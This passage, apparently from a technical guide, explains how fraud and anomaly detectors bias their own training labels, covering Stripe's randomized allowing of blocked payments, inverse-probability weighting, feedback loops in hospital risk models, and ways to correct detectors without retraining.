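Stripe addressed this by allowing a small random share of the payments it would have blocked. In the simplest version, it allows 5% of them and gives each a weight of 20 in training and testing. Manapat illustrated this with invented numbers. Of 1,000,000 payments, 900,000 score below the blocking threshold, and 10,000 of those are fraudulent. Stripe allows 5,000 of the other 100,000, and 4,000 of these are fraudulent. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimated 80,000 fraudulent payments above the threshold, so the model catches 80,000 of 90,000, a recall of 89%. Without the weights, recall would appear to be 4,000 out of 14,000, or 29%.

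The general method is inverse-probability weighting. If p is the chance that a case's outcome becomes known, the case gets a weight of 1/p when it does, and the estimated number of frauds is

N̂ = Σ yᵢ / pᵢ

where the sum runs over the cases with known outcomes, and yᵢ is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise. A fraud with p = 0.05 adds 20 to the total one time in 20 and nothing the other 19 times, which averages to 1. The estimate is therefore right on average, provided that p is correct and never zero.

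A flat 5% wastes money on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent, so Stripe moved to a chance that falls as the score rises. It allows many payments just above the threshold and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at the very top. For each payment it records the score, the chance of allowing it, what the model would have done and what Stripe actually did. Manapat's small example leaves four payments with known outcomes:

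| Score | Chance of allowing it | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Genuine |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | Fraud |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | Genuine |
| 65 | 0.2 | 5 | Fraud |

With a blocking threshold of 50, the blocked weight is 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 56%. The total weight of fraud is 6, so recall is 83%. Raising the threshold to 62 would lift precision to 100% and leave recall unchanged. Four payments are too few to give reliable estimates, but with millions of them a team can test many thresholds and candidate models on the same log without deploying each one.

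Stripe gets this information by allowing some payments it would normally block, and it accepts the resulting fraud losses. Manapat suggested treating these losses as a budget, such as $10,000 a month, that the risk team agrees to accept. Allowing fewer of these payments saves money but makes the estimates less stable. If a fraudulent payment is allowed with probability p, the variance of its contribution to the weighted count is (1 − p)/p, which is 19 when p is 0.05 and 9,999 when p is one in 10,000. When Stripe tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, the figures jumped whenever a payment with a weight (1/p) of 10,000 entered or left the window.

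Treating related payments as separate draws causes another error. A fraudster whose card fails may try it ten times in a row, and those attempts are not independent. Manapat avoided this by making one random choice for the whole checkout session. A team sampling login events would similarly draw whole sessions, or all of one account's activity for the day.

Copying Stripe's method outright would be reckless for a company that automatically locks accounts with high scores, because the damage an intruder could do has no known limit, unlike the loss from a fraudulent payment. Instead, the team can draw a random sample of locked accounts, have reviewers phone the owners about the logins while the accounts stay locked, and weight those verdicts in the same way.

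### Frauds that never become training labels

Blocking is only one of the ways in which a payment network loses labels. Dhama (2026), in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, follows 10,000 frauds among a million monthly payments. The numbers are illustrative, not measurements:

| What happens | Frauds lost | Frauds left |
|---|---|---|
| The card issuer declines the payment | 4,000 | 6,000 |
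| Nobody reports the fraud | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| The report arrives too late for training | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| The report carries the wrong label | About 200 | About 2,300 |

A model trained on the remaining data would learn from about 2,300 correctly labelled frauds. The fraud rate in its data would be about 0.24%, instead of the true 1%. The data would also over-represent frauds that are easy to recognise and that come from banks that report promptly.

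Dhama, who works at Mastercard, proposes estimating the chance that a fraud gets past each of the first three obstacles, then weighting each reported fraud by the inverse of the product of those chances. In the example, the chances are 60%, 67% and 62.5%, which multiply to 25%. Each of the 2,500 reported frauds therefore gets a weight of 4, which brings the total back to 10,000. The method estimates the chances separately for different banks and kinds of payment, because a single average weight would correct the total but not their proportions. Another step adjusts for wrong labels.

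The method doesn't rely on weights alone. It starts from a model's prediction f of how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. If no label arrives, the corrected label in the simplest version is just f. If a label y does arrive, it is

f + w(y − f)

where w is the inverse of the combined chance. Take a real fraud to which the model gave a probability of only 0.3, with a 25% chance of producing a label. When the label arrives, the corrected value is 0.3 + 4 × 0.7, or 3.1. The other three times in four, it is 0.3. The average is exactly 1, the right answer, even though the prediction was poor. If the prediction is right and the chances are wrong, the method is also correct on average. Individual values such as 3.1 make no sense as probabilities, so a second model smooths them before the network uses them for training.

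All this depends on two assumptions. The first is that every payment has some chance of producing a label. If a bank declines every payment to a certain kind of merchant, no weighting can recover how many were fraudulent, and the corrected labels for those payments are only extrapolation. The second is that the recorded data account for everything that links fraud to the decision to decline. Dhama gives the example of a bank with private warnings about certain accounts. The payment network doesn't have those warnings, so the method would underestimate fraud among the payments that the bank declined. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* describes the same problem in medicine, where a doctor's decision to order a test depends partly on information that the model lacks.

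Stripe avoids the second assumption by drawing its sample at random, so it knows each case's chance of selection exactly. Dhama's method has to estimate the chances from past data, and small errors matter when the chances are close to zero. In one example, a small bank appears to report only 15% of its frauds, which implies a weight of 6.7. The method pulls that unreliable figure towards the network's average of 60%, which gives 45% and a weight of 2.2. This makes the results steadier, but if the bank really does report only 15%, its frauds count for too little.

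The paper proves its results mathematically and doesn't test them on real payments. Dhama acknowledges that direct validation is impossible because the true labels don't exist, and suggests indirect checks, such as testing whether the estimate stays stable when the assumptions change slightly. For a stronger check, a network could let through a small random sample of declined payments, as Stripe does, and compare their outcomes with the corrected labels.

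This approach does not work for some kinds of fraud. Dhama (2026), in *Fraud Type Decomposition and the Observation-Mechanism Taxonomy*, describes criminals who invent an identity, make small purchases for months to build up credit, then spend it all at once and disappear. Until then there is no victim and nothing to report, so the chance of a label is zero. Dhama argues that detecting such schemes early requires looking for connections between accounts.

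*Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* also seems to underestimate how long a network should wait for reports before training. It concludes that with corrected labels a typical network could train on payments less than two weeks old, and perhaps on the same day's, instead of waiting 77 to 120 days. The error it sets out to minimise includes a term divided by the share of reports that have arrived. That share is zero on the first day, so the error that day is infinite. The answer of zero days comes from an approximation that is valid only when fraud changes slowly compared with the value of more labels, and the example doesn't meet that condition. Solving the same equation exactly gives about 31 days.

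### Quick verdicts and slow reports

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues dealt with delay differently, and tested their method on more than 75 million card payments from 2013 to 2015. Their data had two kinds of label. Investigators checked the riskiest cards each day, 100 in the experiments, and gave verdicts almost at once. For all other payments, the bank had to wait to see whether cardholders disputed them, and counted undisputed ones as genuine. The main experiments assumed a one-week wait.

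The quick verdicts are up to date, but there are few of them and they cover only payments that already looked suspicious. The slow labels cover everything, but describe last week's fraud. If a team pools them, the slow labels vastly outnumber the verdicts and drown them out. The researchers therefore trained one model on the verdicts and another on the slow labels, then averaged the two models' fraud probabilities. They compared this with the alternatives:

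| Training method | Alert precision, 2013 | Alert precision, 2014–15 | AUROC, 2013 | AUROC, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, averaged | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Verdicts only | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| All labels pooled in one model | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Slow labels only | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Compared with pooling the labels, separating them raised precision by 21 percentage points in the first dataset and 16 in the second. Counting each card only once, however many of its payments raised alerts, reduced the gains to 13 and 12 points. Most of the improvement came from giving the verdicts enough influence, since the model trained only on verdicts was nearly as precise as the combination. But that model was the worst at ranking payments as a whole, as measured by AUROC. It had learned to tell fraud from other suspicious payments, but its training data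 included few ordinary ones. Averaging in the slow labels largely fixed this.

The researchers tried adjusting the equal split between the two models each day based on how well each model had done the day before, but this did not improve the results. Even choosing the best split for each day with hindsight brought very little improvement, and those splits averaged 0.52.

The researchers also tried to correct the verdict-only model with inverse-probability weights, but its precision fell from 0.73 to 0.59 in the first dataset and to 0.68 in the second. Investigators are most likely to check the riskiest payments, so those payments got the smallest weights, and the model learned least from the cases it most needed to recognise. The same kind of weighting did help when the researchers instead created a biased sample by choosing at random among payments over €500.

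This is consistent with Stripe's experience. Weights make a sample resemble the whole stream, which a team needs to estimate recall. But a model that has to pick the 100 most suspicious cases out of 200,000 may learn more from a sample full of suspicious ones. The login monitor's team can safely use weights to estimate how many intrusions the monitor misses, but should compare weighted and unweighted training before choosing one.

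The team also has its own slow labels, such as an employee's report of strange activity or an investigation that traces a breach back to a login three months earlier. These are especially valuable because they can reveal what the detector missed. But the absence of a report means less than it does for card payments. Cardholders get a statement listing every payment and lose money if they ignore a fraudulent one, while most employees never see a list of their own logins. A bank can reasonably count a payment as genuine after enough time without a dispute, but a login that nobody has reported may still be an intrusion.

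## When the detector influences its own training labels

Suppose the login monitor gives a harmless login a score of 0.97 and shows that number at the top of the alert. The reviewer finds nothing conclusive but labels it an intrusion because the score is high. When the team retrains on that label, the monitor learns to score similar logins even higher.

A correct alert can also produce a misleading label. Suppose the monitor flags a login with a stolen password, and an analyst resets the password before the intruder can do anything. If the team labels logins by whether damage followed, this one is labeled harmless, and the monitor learns to give similar logins lower scores.

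Hiding the score would probably have prevented the reviewer's mistake. It would not have helped with the stolen password, because that record is accurate and no damage followed.

### A model of accepted errors

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, describe how accepted errors get into training data. Let y be a case's true label, with 1 for an anomaly and 0 for a normal case, and let ŷ be the label the team trains on. The detector flags a case if its score f(x) is at least the threshold τ. Then:

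- ŷ = 1 if y = 1
- ŷ = 1 if y = 0, f(x) ≥ τ and z = 1
- ŷ = 0 otherwise

Here z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Real anomalies always get the right label, and so do normal cases that the detector doesn't flag. A false alarm is labeled an anomaly with probability p, which is 1 if reviewers always defer to the detector and 0 if they never do. Retraining on these wrong labels produces more false alarms, which lead to more wrong labels. The researchers call this cycle error amplification. The same reasoning applies if missed anomalies cause the wrong labels instead.

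The login monitor raises 1,000 false alarms a day, so a p of only 0.1 would add 100 false intrusions to the training data each day, more than the 80 real ones it catches.

### Two decades of simulated hospital updates

Adam and colleagues tested this on records of about 31,000 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, using models that predicted whether a patient would die within 48 hours. A wrong prediction of death can come true if it persuades doctors to replace treatment with palliative care. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this kind of cycle a self-fulfilling feedback loop.

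The researchers trained each model on data from 1996 to 1998 and retrained it every year until 2019. Before each retraining, they relabeled every wrongly flagged survivor as a death. This sets p at 1, a deliberate worst case in which every false alarm leads to a death.

The starting threshold made a large difference. The threshold that maximised the F1 score wrongly flagged 19% of survivors, while a stricter one with a slightly lower F1 score wrongly flagged 9%. The stricter threshold also led to a higher average AUROC after 2002 and a better final F1 score for the largest model. The researchers recommend simulating several updates before choosing a threshold, instead of picking the one that performs best initially.

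Both rates are far above the login monitor's 0.1%, but intrusions are so rare that the monitor could still add more false labels for each real case. If a tenth of patients die, a 9% rate adds about eight false death labels for every ten real deaths. If reviewers accepted all the login monitor's false alarms, they would add 100 false intrusion labels for every ten real intrusions.

Correcting labels worked better than tightening the threshold. A model that wrongly flagged 20% of survivors, with half of those errors corrected at random, did considerably better over time than one that flagged 10% with none corrected, although both started with about the same number of flipped labels. A stricter threshold removes only errors that scored just above the old threshold, while random correction also removes some of the most confident errors. Real reviewers probably correct fewer of these confident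 errors, since a high score is harder to overrule, so the benefit may be smaller in practice.

More flexible models deteriorated faster. With 20% of survivors wrongly flagged, a simple logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, declined much less than a neural network with four hidden layers. The large network could fit the false labels as well as the true ones. At 10%, model size made no clear difference. Two standard ways to restrain a network also helped substantially: dropout, which switches off random parts of it during training, and weight decay, which penalises large weights.

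As long as the researchers kept all their data, including the original clean records, retraining after every 500 cases gave about the same result as retraining after every 2,500. When they instead used a sliding window that discarded the oldest cases, frequent retraining gave clearly worse results once the original records had dropped out.

Discarding every new case that the model had flagged was the crudest remedy, but it worked best on the hospital records. Giving more weight to cases that agreed with a clean validation set came second, though it took the most computation and slowed learning when the labels were correct.

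A method that needs fewer resources adjusts training for a known rate of false labels. If 20% of normal cases are falsely labeled as anomalies, a case with a 10% chance of being an anomaly has a 28% chance of being recorded as one (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9). Training compares the 28% with the recorded labels, so the model's underlying estimate stays at 10%. This helped more on the hospital records than on a set of income records. The method treats every normal case as equally likely to get a false label, although only flagged cases can get one.

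Methods for finding individual false labels did poorly. On the income records, three such methods beat chance at finding randomly placed errors, but on a set of credit records, none of them beat chance at finding contaminated labels. A contaminated label is hard to spot because it fits the pattern the detector has already learned, whereas a random error tends to contradict the labels of similar cases.

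### Why AUROC can miss the decline

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, an earlier study of the same hospital's records, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) updated a logistic regression 50 times with contaminated labels. The model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors at the start. That share kept rising, while AUROC on clean test cases stayed level.

The false labels had raised survivors' scores without much changing the order of patients, and AUROC measures only that order. The researchers also reset the threshold after each update to keep the false alarm rate at 20% according to the recorded labels, which counted accepted false alarms as correct. If the login monitor's reviewers accept 100 of 1,000 false alarms, the records show 900. A team that allows 1,000 false alarms would then lower the threshold until the records show 1,000 again, but the true number would be about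 1,110.

AUROC does fall in more flexible models. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, did worse after yearly updates with contaminated labels than one that was never updated. With clean labels, updating yearly was clearly better than not updating. A stable AUROC therefore doesn't rule out contamination.

Adam and colleagues suggest watching the share of recorded anomalies that the detector had flagged, since a jump after deployment may mean that its errors are becoming labels. The login monitor's team can't use this test on ordinary verdicts because the share is already close to 100%. The team would need verdicts on randomly chosen cases from before and after deployment.

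The update method also affects how quickly the false alarm rate rises. The rate rose fastest with online updating, which adjusts the current model once for each new batch and ignores earlier data. It rose most slowly when updates used all the data, including the original training set, whether the model was fully refitted or adjusted once. Fully refitting on only the past year of data was among the worst options, although an earlier study of this hospital had found it best for adapting to a new records system in 2008. A team that discards old cases in response to drift may therefore lose its only uncontaminated labels.

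The 2020 study also varied how much the simulated clinicians deferred to the model. Replacing blind trust with partial trust slowed the rise in false alarms considerably, while the clinicians' own error rate had little effect. In another version, clinicians relied on the model less as its measured false alarm rate rose, which helped with one type of model but failed with the random forest. The study measured that rate on the original training data, where the random forest appeared to be improving, so the clinicians trusted it more as it got worse on new patients.

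### When a useful alert looks like a false alarm

Hospitals also contaminate labels when they prevent the outcomes their models predict. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this with data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. They defined the effective intervention rate as the share of correct alerts that lead staff to prevent the outcome.

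For a model predicting death after admission to intensive care, they set the effective intervention rate at 5% and retrained once. AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity, the share of survivors correctly not flagged, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. Those figures exaggerate the typical loss, because specificity varied a lot between updates. Averaged over all the retrainings, it fell from 0.60 to 0.48. At an effective intervention rate of 50%, it was only a little lower, at 0.41.

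The simulation also assumed that 1% of patients whom the model rightly rated as safe would die because staff paid them less attention. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 would die, this adds about four deaths, nearly as many as the four or five that the alerts prevent. The added deaths occur among patients with low scores, so they may account for much of the damage to the model.

St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced CHARTwatch in October 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards would deteriorate. According to *From compute to care*, the software runs every hour and pages doctors and the nurse in charge when a patient is at high risk. Before deciding whether to retrain it, Colacci, Adam and colleagues used surveys and patients' charts to study 100 consecutive alerts, as they report in a 2025 poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*.

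Staff had already expected 36 of the 100 predictions, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. They tended to take more action after agreeing. Clinicians at this hospital therefore deferred far less than those in the worst-case simulations, who always deferred, though the poster doesn't show whether they were right to disagree.

The researchers observed those responses and actions but simulated the effects of retraining, using several assumed rates at which alerts save patients. A rate of 10% came closest to their observations. They estimate that contamination would lower CHARTwatch's AUROC by less than 2% at each retraining, but that the losses would add up. Five retrainings, each losing just under two points, could lower an AUROC of 0.85 to about 0.75. Removing suspect outcomes reduced the loss in the simulations, though the researchers say only that it "may help".

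The 10% rate is uncertain. Nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient without the alert, so the researchers inferred it from surveys and charts. Even if those judgements were all correct, ten successes in 100 alerts would be compatible with a true rate from 5% to 18%. No fuller account of the study seems to have appeared.

The Toronto estimate is much milder than the result from Vaid and colleagues, although it assumes more contamination. It assumes that CHARTwatch catches 70% of deteriorating patients and saves 10% of those, which changes 7% of the outcomes. The simulation by Vaid and colleagues changed only 4.5% by preventing deaths. Neglect, the models and the data may each explain part of the difference, so a team can't apply either figure to its own detector.

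One system can also distort the labels used to train another. In a second simulation, Vaid and colleagues found that using a model to prevent kidney injury made it harder to train a later model to predict death, because some of the prevented injuries would have been fatal. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) uses data from King's College Hospital in London to show that evaluating a new model can give paradoxical results if researchers ignore the warning systems already in use.

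### Updates that alternate or settle on the wrong answer

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses what happens if a team repeatedly replaces a risk score with one trained on the latest outcomes. Suppose a factory's detector flags machines with a certain vibration, and 80% of them would fail within a month if nobody repaired them. Repairs lower the failure rate to 10%. The next version learns that such machines rarely fail, so it doesn't flag them and nobody repairs them. Failures return to 80%, and the version after that flags them again.

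In symbols, if ρₑ is the score from one version, the next version's score is

ρₑ₊₁ = h(ρₑ)

where h gives the failure rate after people have acted on the score. Higher scores prompt more repairs and so fewer failures, which means that h slopes downward and has exactly one point where the score equals the resulting failure rate. If the slope there is −1 or steeper, the scores end up alternating between two values, unless they happen to start at that point. An alert threshold can cause this because a small change in the score switches repairs on or off.

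If people respond more gradually, the scores can settle. Suppose maintenance increases in proportion to the score ρ, so that the failure rate is 0.8 × (1 − ρ). Successive versions of the detector give scores of 0.80, 0.16, 0.67 and 0.26, and eventually approach 0.44. That is the correct failure rate for machines that receive the corresponding amount of maintenance. Without maintenance the rate is still 0.80, so an engineer who reads 0.44 as the risk for an unmaintained machine will greatly underestimate it. Liley and colleagues prove that stable scores don't generally lead to the best use of limited maintenance, and that a better training method can even make a detector perform worse.

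The proofs assume that each version learns only from the latest period and that the effects of earlier repairs have worn off. A team that keeps older data can notice the alternation, but still has to work out whether the old records differ because of repairs or drift.

Whether a label can be flipped this way depends on what it means. Vaid and colleagues point out that models of a patient's present condition don't have this problem, because treatment can't change a past diagnosis. The same is true of the login monitor if its label records whether the login was an intruder's, since resetting the password afterwards doesn't change that. But when a detector predicts future harm, such as machine failure, acting on the prediction can still flip the label.

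### When the bias stays bounded

Contamination doesn't always grow without limit. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, consider a training set that grows in rounds. In each round, people label m new cases independently and the current model labels k more. If a single round of training shifts some measure of bias by at most δ, such as the share of cases labelled as anomalies, the total shift never exceeds

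δ × (m + k) / m

If people label half the new cases, the limit is 2δ, and if they label a fifth, it is 5δ. The result requires human labels from the original, uninfluenced source in every round. The mix of cases must stay the same, and δ must not increase as the dataset grows. δ must also hold for any labels the model might receive on those cases, not only the initial ones.

The shift stayed well below the limit in an image experiment in which half the pictures were of dogs. After 90 rounds with 80% of new labels coming from the model, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points. Another experiment used photographs of activities in which about 70% of the people were labelled female. The first model already predicted "female" for 90%, a shift of 20 points. Even with half the labels coming from people, the limit was therefore 40 points above 70%, or 110%, which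 is too high to constrain the share. The share predicted as female reached 95% within 16 rounds.

Models that always choose the most likely label are prone to distorting their own training data. Suppose 7% of a group of alerts are intrusions, but the login monitor can't distinguish them from the rest. If software closes each alert with its most likely verdict, it labels them all normal, and the new data includes none of these intrusions as intrusions. Labeling a random 7% as intrusions would preserve the overall proportion, but most of those labels would go to normal alerts, so this method is unsuitable for handling real alerts.

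When a reviewer follows the score, the verdict counts toward k, not m, even though a person entered it. If reviewers judge only one alert in ten independently, the limit is ten times δ. The login monitor's labels are also selective, so they don't meet the requirement for a representative human sample. The theorem is more useful for showing why a steady supply of independent labels matters than for guaranteeing the monitor's safety.

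Bounded bias can still be large. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a recommendation system whose decisions changed the outcomes it later learned from. The system's prediction error grew for about 10,000 steps, then settled at roughly 0.2 for one group of users and −0.2 for another.

### Getting labels that the detector has not influenced

The most direct way to reduce deference is blind review, where the reviewer records a verdict before seeing the score. Adam and colleagues propose asking clinicians for an opinion just before and just after they see a prediction, for a random fraction of patients to avoid disrupting their work. The login monitor's team could do the same and keep both verdicts. The verdict recorded before seeing the score is the safer training label, though the later one may be better for deciding whether to lock an account, since the score contains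 useful information.

Hiding the detector's score doesn't fully remove its influence, because reviewers know that anything in their queue has probably triggered an alert. Mixing in unflagged cases makes being in the queue less informative. Reviewers who give a verdict before and after seeing the score may also stick to their first one for consistency, which would make the score's influence look smaller than it is. To avoid this, the team could withhold the score throughout review for a random half of alerts. If reviewers record 12% of high-scoring alerts as intrusions when they see the score and 8% when they don't, the score is changing their verdicts.

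Blind reviewers can still repeat the detector's mistakes if they rely on the same evidence. Evidence from another source is better, such as a phone call to the employee or an inspection of the part that a factory's detector rejected. It helps only if the team collects it regardless of the score, at least for a random sample of cases. If the team calls only about high-scoring logins, the detector still determines which errors the team finds.

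When staff might prevent the harm, the label should describe the condition that called for action. In *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, trained reviewers read patients' charts and decided whether a high risk score reflected real deterioration or a false alarm, such as a fast heartbeat from getting out of bed. They also recorded which treatments would have been lifesaving. An alert could therefore count as true even if the patient recovered after treatment. However, the reviewers knew that the score had been high, so they may have deferred to it.

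Liley and colleagues suggest a random hold-out group for whom nobody calculates a score. The group's outcomes show what happens without the detector, but its members lose any benefit the detector provides. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens note in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that evaluating a model only on an untreated group is unbiased but wastes the data from everyone else. A factory might accept a few extra failures on cheap machines to keep such a group, but a security team can't reasonably leave suspected intruders alone. The team also can't measure the detector's influence with a silent trial, in which nobody sees the detector's output, because that influence arises only when people see the output.

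Teams should also record what they did about each alert, and when. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking patients affected by predictions. Such records can also reveal when alerts may be affecting the model's inputs. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) examined logs from a hospital model that relied partly on the time since a patient's last laboratory test as a sign of clinical concern. In the four hours after an alarm, 74% of patients had a test, compared with 60% in randomly chosen periods. The comparison doesn't prove that the alarms caused the tests, but if they did, the model was influencing its own inputs as well as its labels.

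### What excluding suspect cases does to the data

Discarding contaminated cases changes which cases remain, although it seems safer than training on them. Suppose a hospital's detector flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help. Staff act on 50 of the alerts, 30 for patients who would deteriorate and 20 for patients who would not, and prevent deterioration in four patients.

| Training data | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Apparent risk |
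|---|---|---|---|
| Without any action | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| All 100 recorded outcomes | 36 | 64 | 36% |
| Excluding flagged patients who did not deteriorate | 36 | 0 | 100% |
| Excluding patients on whom staff acted | 10 | 40 | 20% |

Colacci and colleagues used the rule in the third row. It removes the four misleading labels, but it also removes 60 correct ones and makes it look as if every flagged patient deteriorates. Excluding only the patients staff acted on keeps more of the data but underestimates the risk, because staff were more likely to help those who needed it. In this example, leaving the data unchanged gives the most accurate estimate, though the error could build up over repeated retraining.

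This is consistent with the finding that exclusion can protect AUROC, because a detector may rank patients well while greatly overestimating their risk. The team would notice the overestimation only when the detector raised too many alerts. Adam and colleagues also found that discarding flagged cases improved AUROC on their hospital data even when there was no contamination, so part of the apparent benefit may have come from something other than avoiding contamination. In simulations by Vaid and colleagues, it helped to exclude patients whose predictions staff had acted on, but this did not restore the lost specificity.

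For the login monitor, excluding every flagged case would discard the 80 intrusions it catches each day and nearly every verdict its reviewers give. The team should exclude only cases with specific evidence of influence, such as a verdict that changed after the reviewer saw the score, and have someone review those cases without seeing the score if possible. If the team must exclude more, it can weight each remaining case by the inverse of its probability of being kept, as long as the exclusion rule doesn't remove any kind of case entirely.

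## Correcting a detector without retraining it

Once the login monitor's team has a verdict it trusts, the team can often act on it the same day. For the accountant's login, the team could write an exception for similar logins, add the login to a store of normal examples, or raise the threshold. None of these changes involves training, and each takes effect on the next event. An exception may affect only one person's logins, while a new threshold changes the outcome for every event that scores between the old and new thresholds.

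Teams routinely make such corrections, but mostly by hand and out of habit. The 2026 survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* found no formal, auditable way to turn verdicts into these corrections without creating blind spots that attackers could control.

### Exceptions for particular cases

An exception is a condition under which the detector raises no alert, whatever the score. The team might write one for the accountant's account that applies only on the known laptop, from the home address, until the end of the quarter. An intruder who used the stolen password on another machine would still trigger an alert.

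In its guidance for Sentinel, a security monitoring product, Microsoft recommends combining conditions in this way to reduce the risk of misses. But the filter in its example mistakenly joins two conditions with "and" instead of "or". It keeps an event only if the address is not 10.0.0.8 and the user is not a certain person, so it discards everything from that address and everything that person does from any address. The aim was to discard only events that match both. A team can catch this kind of mistake by running a new exception on last month's events and counting the alerts it would have removed.

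Deleting an exception brings back future alerts but not past ones. In Elastic's *Reduce noise and false positives*, guidance from another security software maker, an exception stops the system from writing an alert record, so the team can investigate later only if it has kept the original logs. Sentinel's automation rules, which expire after 24 hours by default, let the system open an incident and immediately close it with a recorded reason. This is easier to undo because the team can list and review everything the rule closed if the account turns out to be compromised. These automatic closures should stay out of the training data, since no reviewer looked at them.

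An expiry date matters because people rarely go back and remove exceptions. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that most exclusions in public detection rules last for years. They point out that an analyst flooded with alerts has good reason to add an exclusion, but nobody is responsible for removing it. Anyone who tries to remove one has to work out what it was for and whether anything now depends on it. Exclusions lasted just as long in rules that were the only ones covering a particular attack technique. Nearly a third of the narrowing of rules came from adding a value to an existing list, which is easy to overlook when comparing two versions of a rule.

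Attackers can exploit some exceptions far more easily than others. Among exceptions based on a file's path, 64% would also apply to a malicious program with no special privileges if the attacker gave it the right file name. The login monitor's team would make the same mistake if its exception recognised the accountant's laptop by name, which an intruder can copy. A cryptographic certificate stored on the laptop is much harder to fake.

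### Matching new alerts to past false alarms

An exception with exact conditions doesn't cover near repeats, such as the accountant working from a hotel the following week. Pastoriza, Yousfi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Anomaly Detection (RAAD)*, look for similar cases instead. Their method works like this:

1. When a reviewer marks an alert as a false alarm, the system stores the case's embedding, a list of numbers that represents it.
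2. For each new case, the system finds the stored false alarm with the highest cosine similarity. This measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and 1 means exactly the same.
3. The system converts the similarity into a confidence c that the new case is another false alarm of the same kind. If the similarity is at least a set value, usually 0.95, c equals the similarity. Below that value, c drops along a curve. An optional factor also reduces c if the two embeddings are far apart.
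4. The system multiplies the detector's anomaly probability p by (1 − c).

A login with an anomaly probability of 0.97 and a similarity of 0.98 to a stored false alarm gets a corrected score of 0.97 × (1 − 0.98), or about 0.02, and raises no alert. For detectors whose scores have no upper limit, an S-shaped curve sets the multiplier, and the score is halved when the similarity equals a set value.

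The researchers tried this on network traffic, web addresses and handwritten digits:

| Data | Detector | False alarms before | False alarms removed | True detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Autoencoder | 9,200 | 9,185 | 0 |
| Web addresses | Simple neural network | 1,433 | 36 | 7 |
| Web addresses | Recurrent network | 1,291 | 121 | 32 |
| Web addresses | LSTM, another recurrent network | 1,497 | 116 | 40 |
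| Digits (best result) | Image network | 58 | 58 | 14 |

The F1 score rose in every row, but the LSTM lost one true detection for about every three false alarms it eliminated. That is a worse result overall if missing a malicious address does more harm than making three unnecessary checks.

The striking network result is probably inflated. The researchers deliberately undertrained that detector slightly. They also describe running each detector, storing its mistakes and rerunning everything with adjusted settings, but they don't mention a separate test set. A case compared with its own stored copy has a similarity of 1, so its anomaly probability drops to zero. Some of the 9,185 may have disappeared for that reason. This can't have happened with most of the web addresses, because storing and retesting all 1,433 false alarms would have removed every one.

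This method can only lower anomaly scores, so it may make the detector miss more anomalies and cannot recover those it already misses. It also relies on embeddings that separate harmless cases from harmful ones. Pastoriza and colleagues think it can improve a detector that is already very precise but is unlikely to help a poor or even a good one.

To undo a correction, the team deletes the stored example. If the detector itself produces the embeddings, retraining it changes them, so the team then has to recompute the stored embeddings from the saved inputs or throw them away.

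### Editing the stored examples of normality

Some detectors consist largely of stored normal examples and score a new case by its distance from them. Suppose a factory measures how far a part sits from its intended position. The stored normal parts have measurements of 1, 2 and 3, and the detector flags any part whose measurement differs from the nearest of these by 2 or more.

A normal part at 6 causes a false alarm because it is 3 away from the nearest stored example. Storing 6 as a normal example clears the alarm, but it also raises the upper end of the accepted range from just below 5 to just below 8. The detector now misses a defect at 7.5, which was previously 4.5 from the nearest example and is now only 1.5 away.

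The other corrections would clear the same part with different side effects:

| Correction | Normal part at 6 | Defect at 7.5 | Defect at −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | False alarm | Caught | Caught |
| Exception for 5.9 to 6.1 | Cleared | Caught | Caught |
| Store 6 as normal | Cleared | Missed | Caught |
| Raise the threshold to 3.5 | Cleared | Caught | Missed |

The exception does the least harm here, but it would not clear another normal part at 6.3, whereas storing the example would. The threshold change affects measurements on both sides, though in this case the detector still flags the defect at 7.5. Which correction does the most harm depends on where the defects lie, so the team has to test each one on known defects.

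Deleting the 6 reverses the edit in this example. In a larger store with a size limit, the software may have deleted older examples to make room, and you can restore those only from a saved copy of the whole store.

### Edit rules for a memory of image patches

In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari apply such edits to PatchCore, a detector for product photographs. PatchCore divides each photograph into 784 patches and describes each patch with 1,536 numbers. It keeps a small selection of patches from normal photographs in a memory bank. In the version the researchers used, a patch's score is its average distance from the nine nearest stored patches, and the photograph's anomaly score is its highest patch score.

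The reviewer only labels images as normal or defective. If a flagged image is normal, the system adds its 784 patches to the memory. If the memory then exceeds 12,000 patches, the system deletes patches at random to return to that limit. If an unflagged image is defective, the system finds the image's most isolated patch and deletes the five stored patches nearest to it, which should make similar defects score higher in future.

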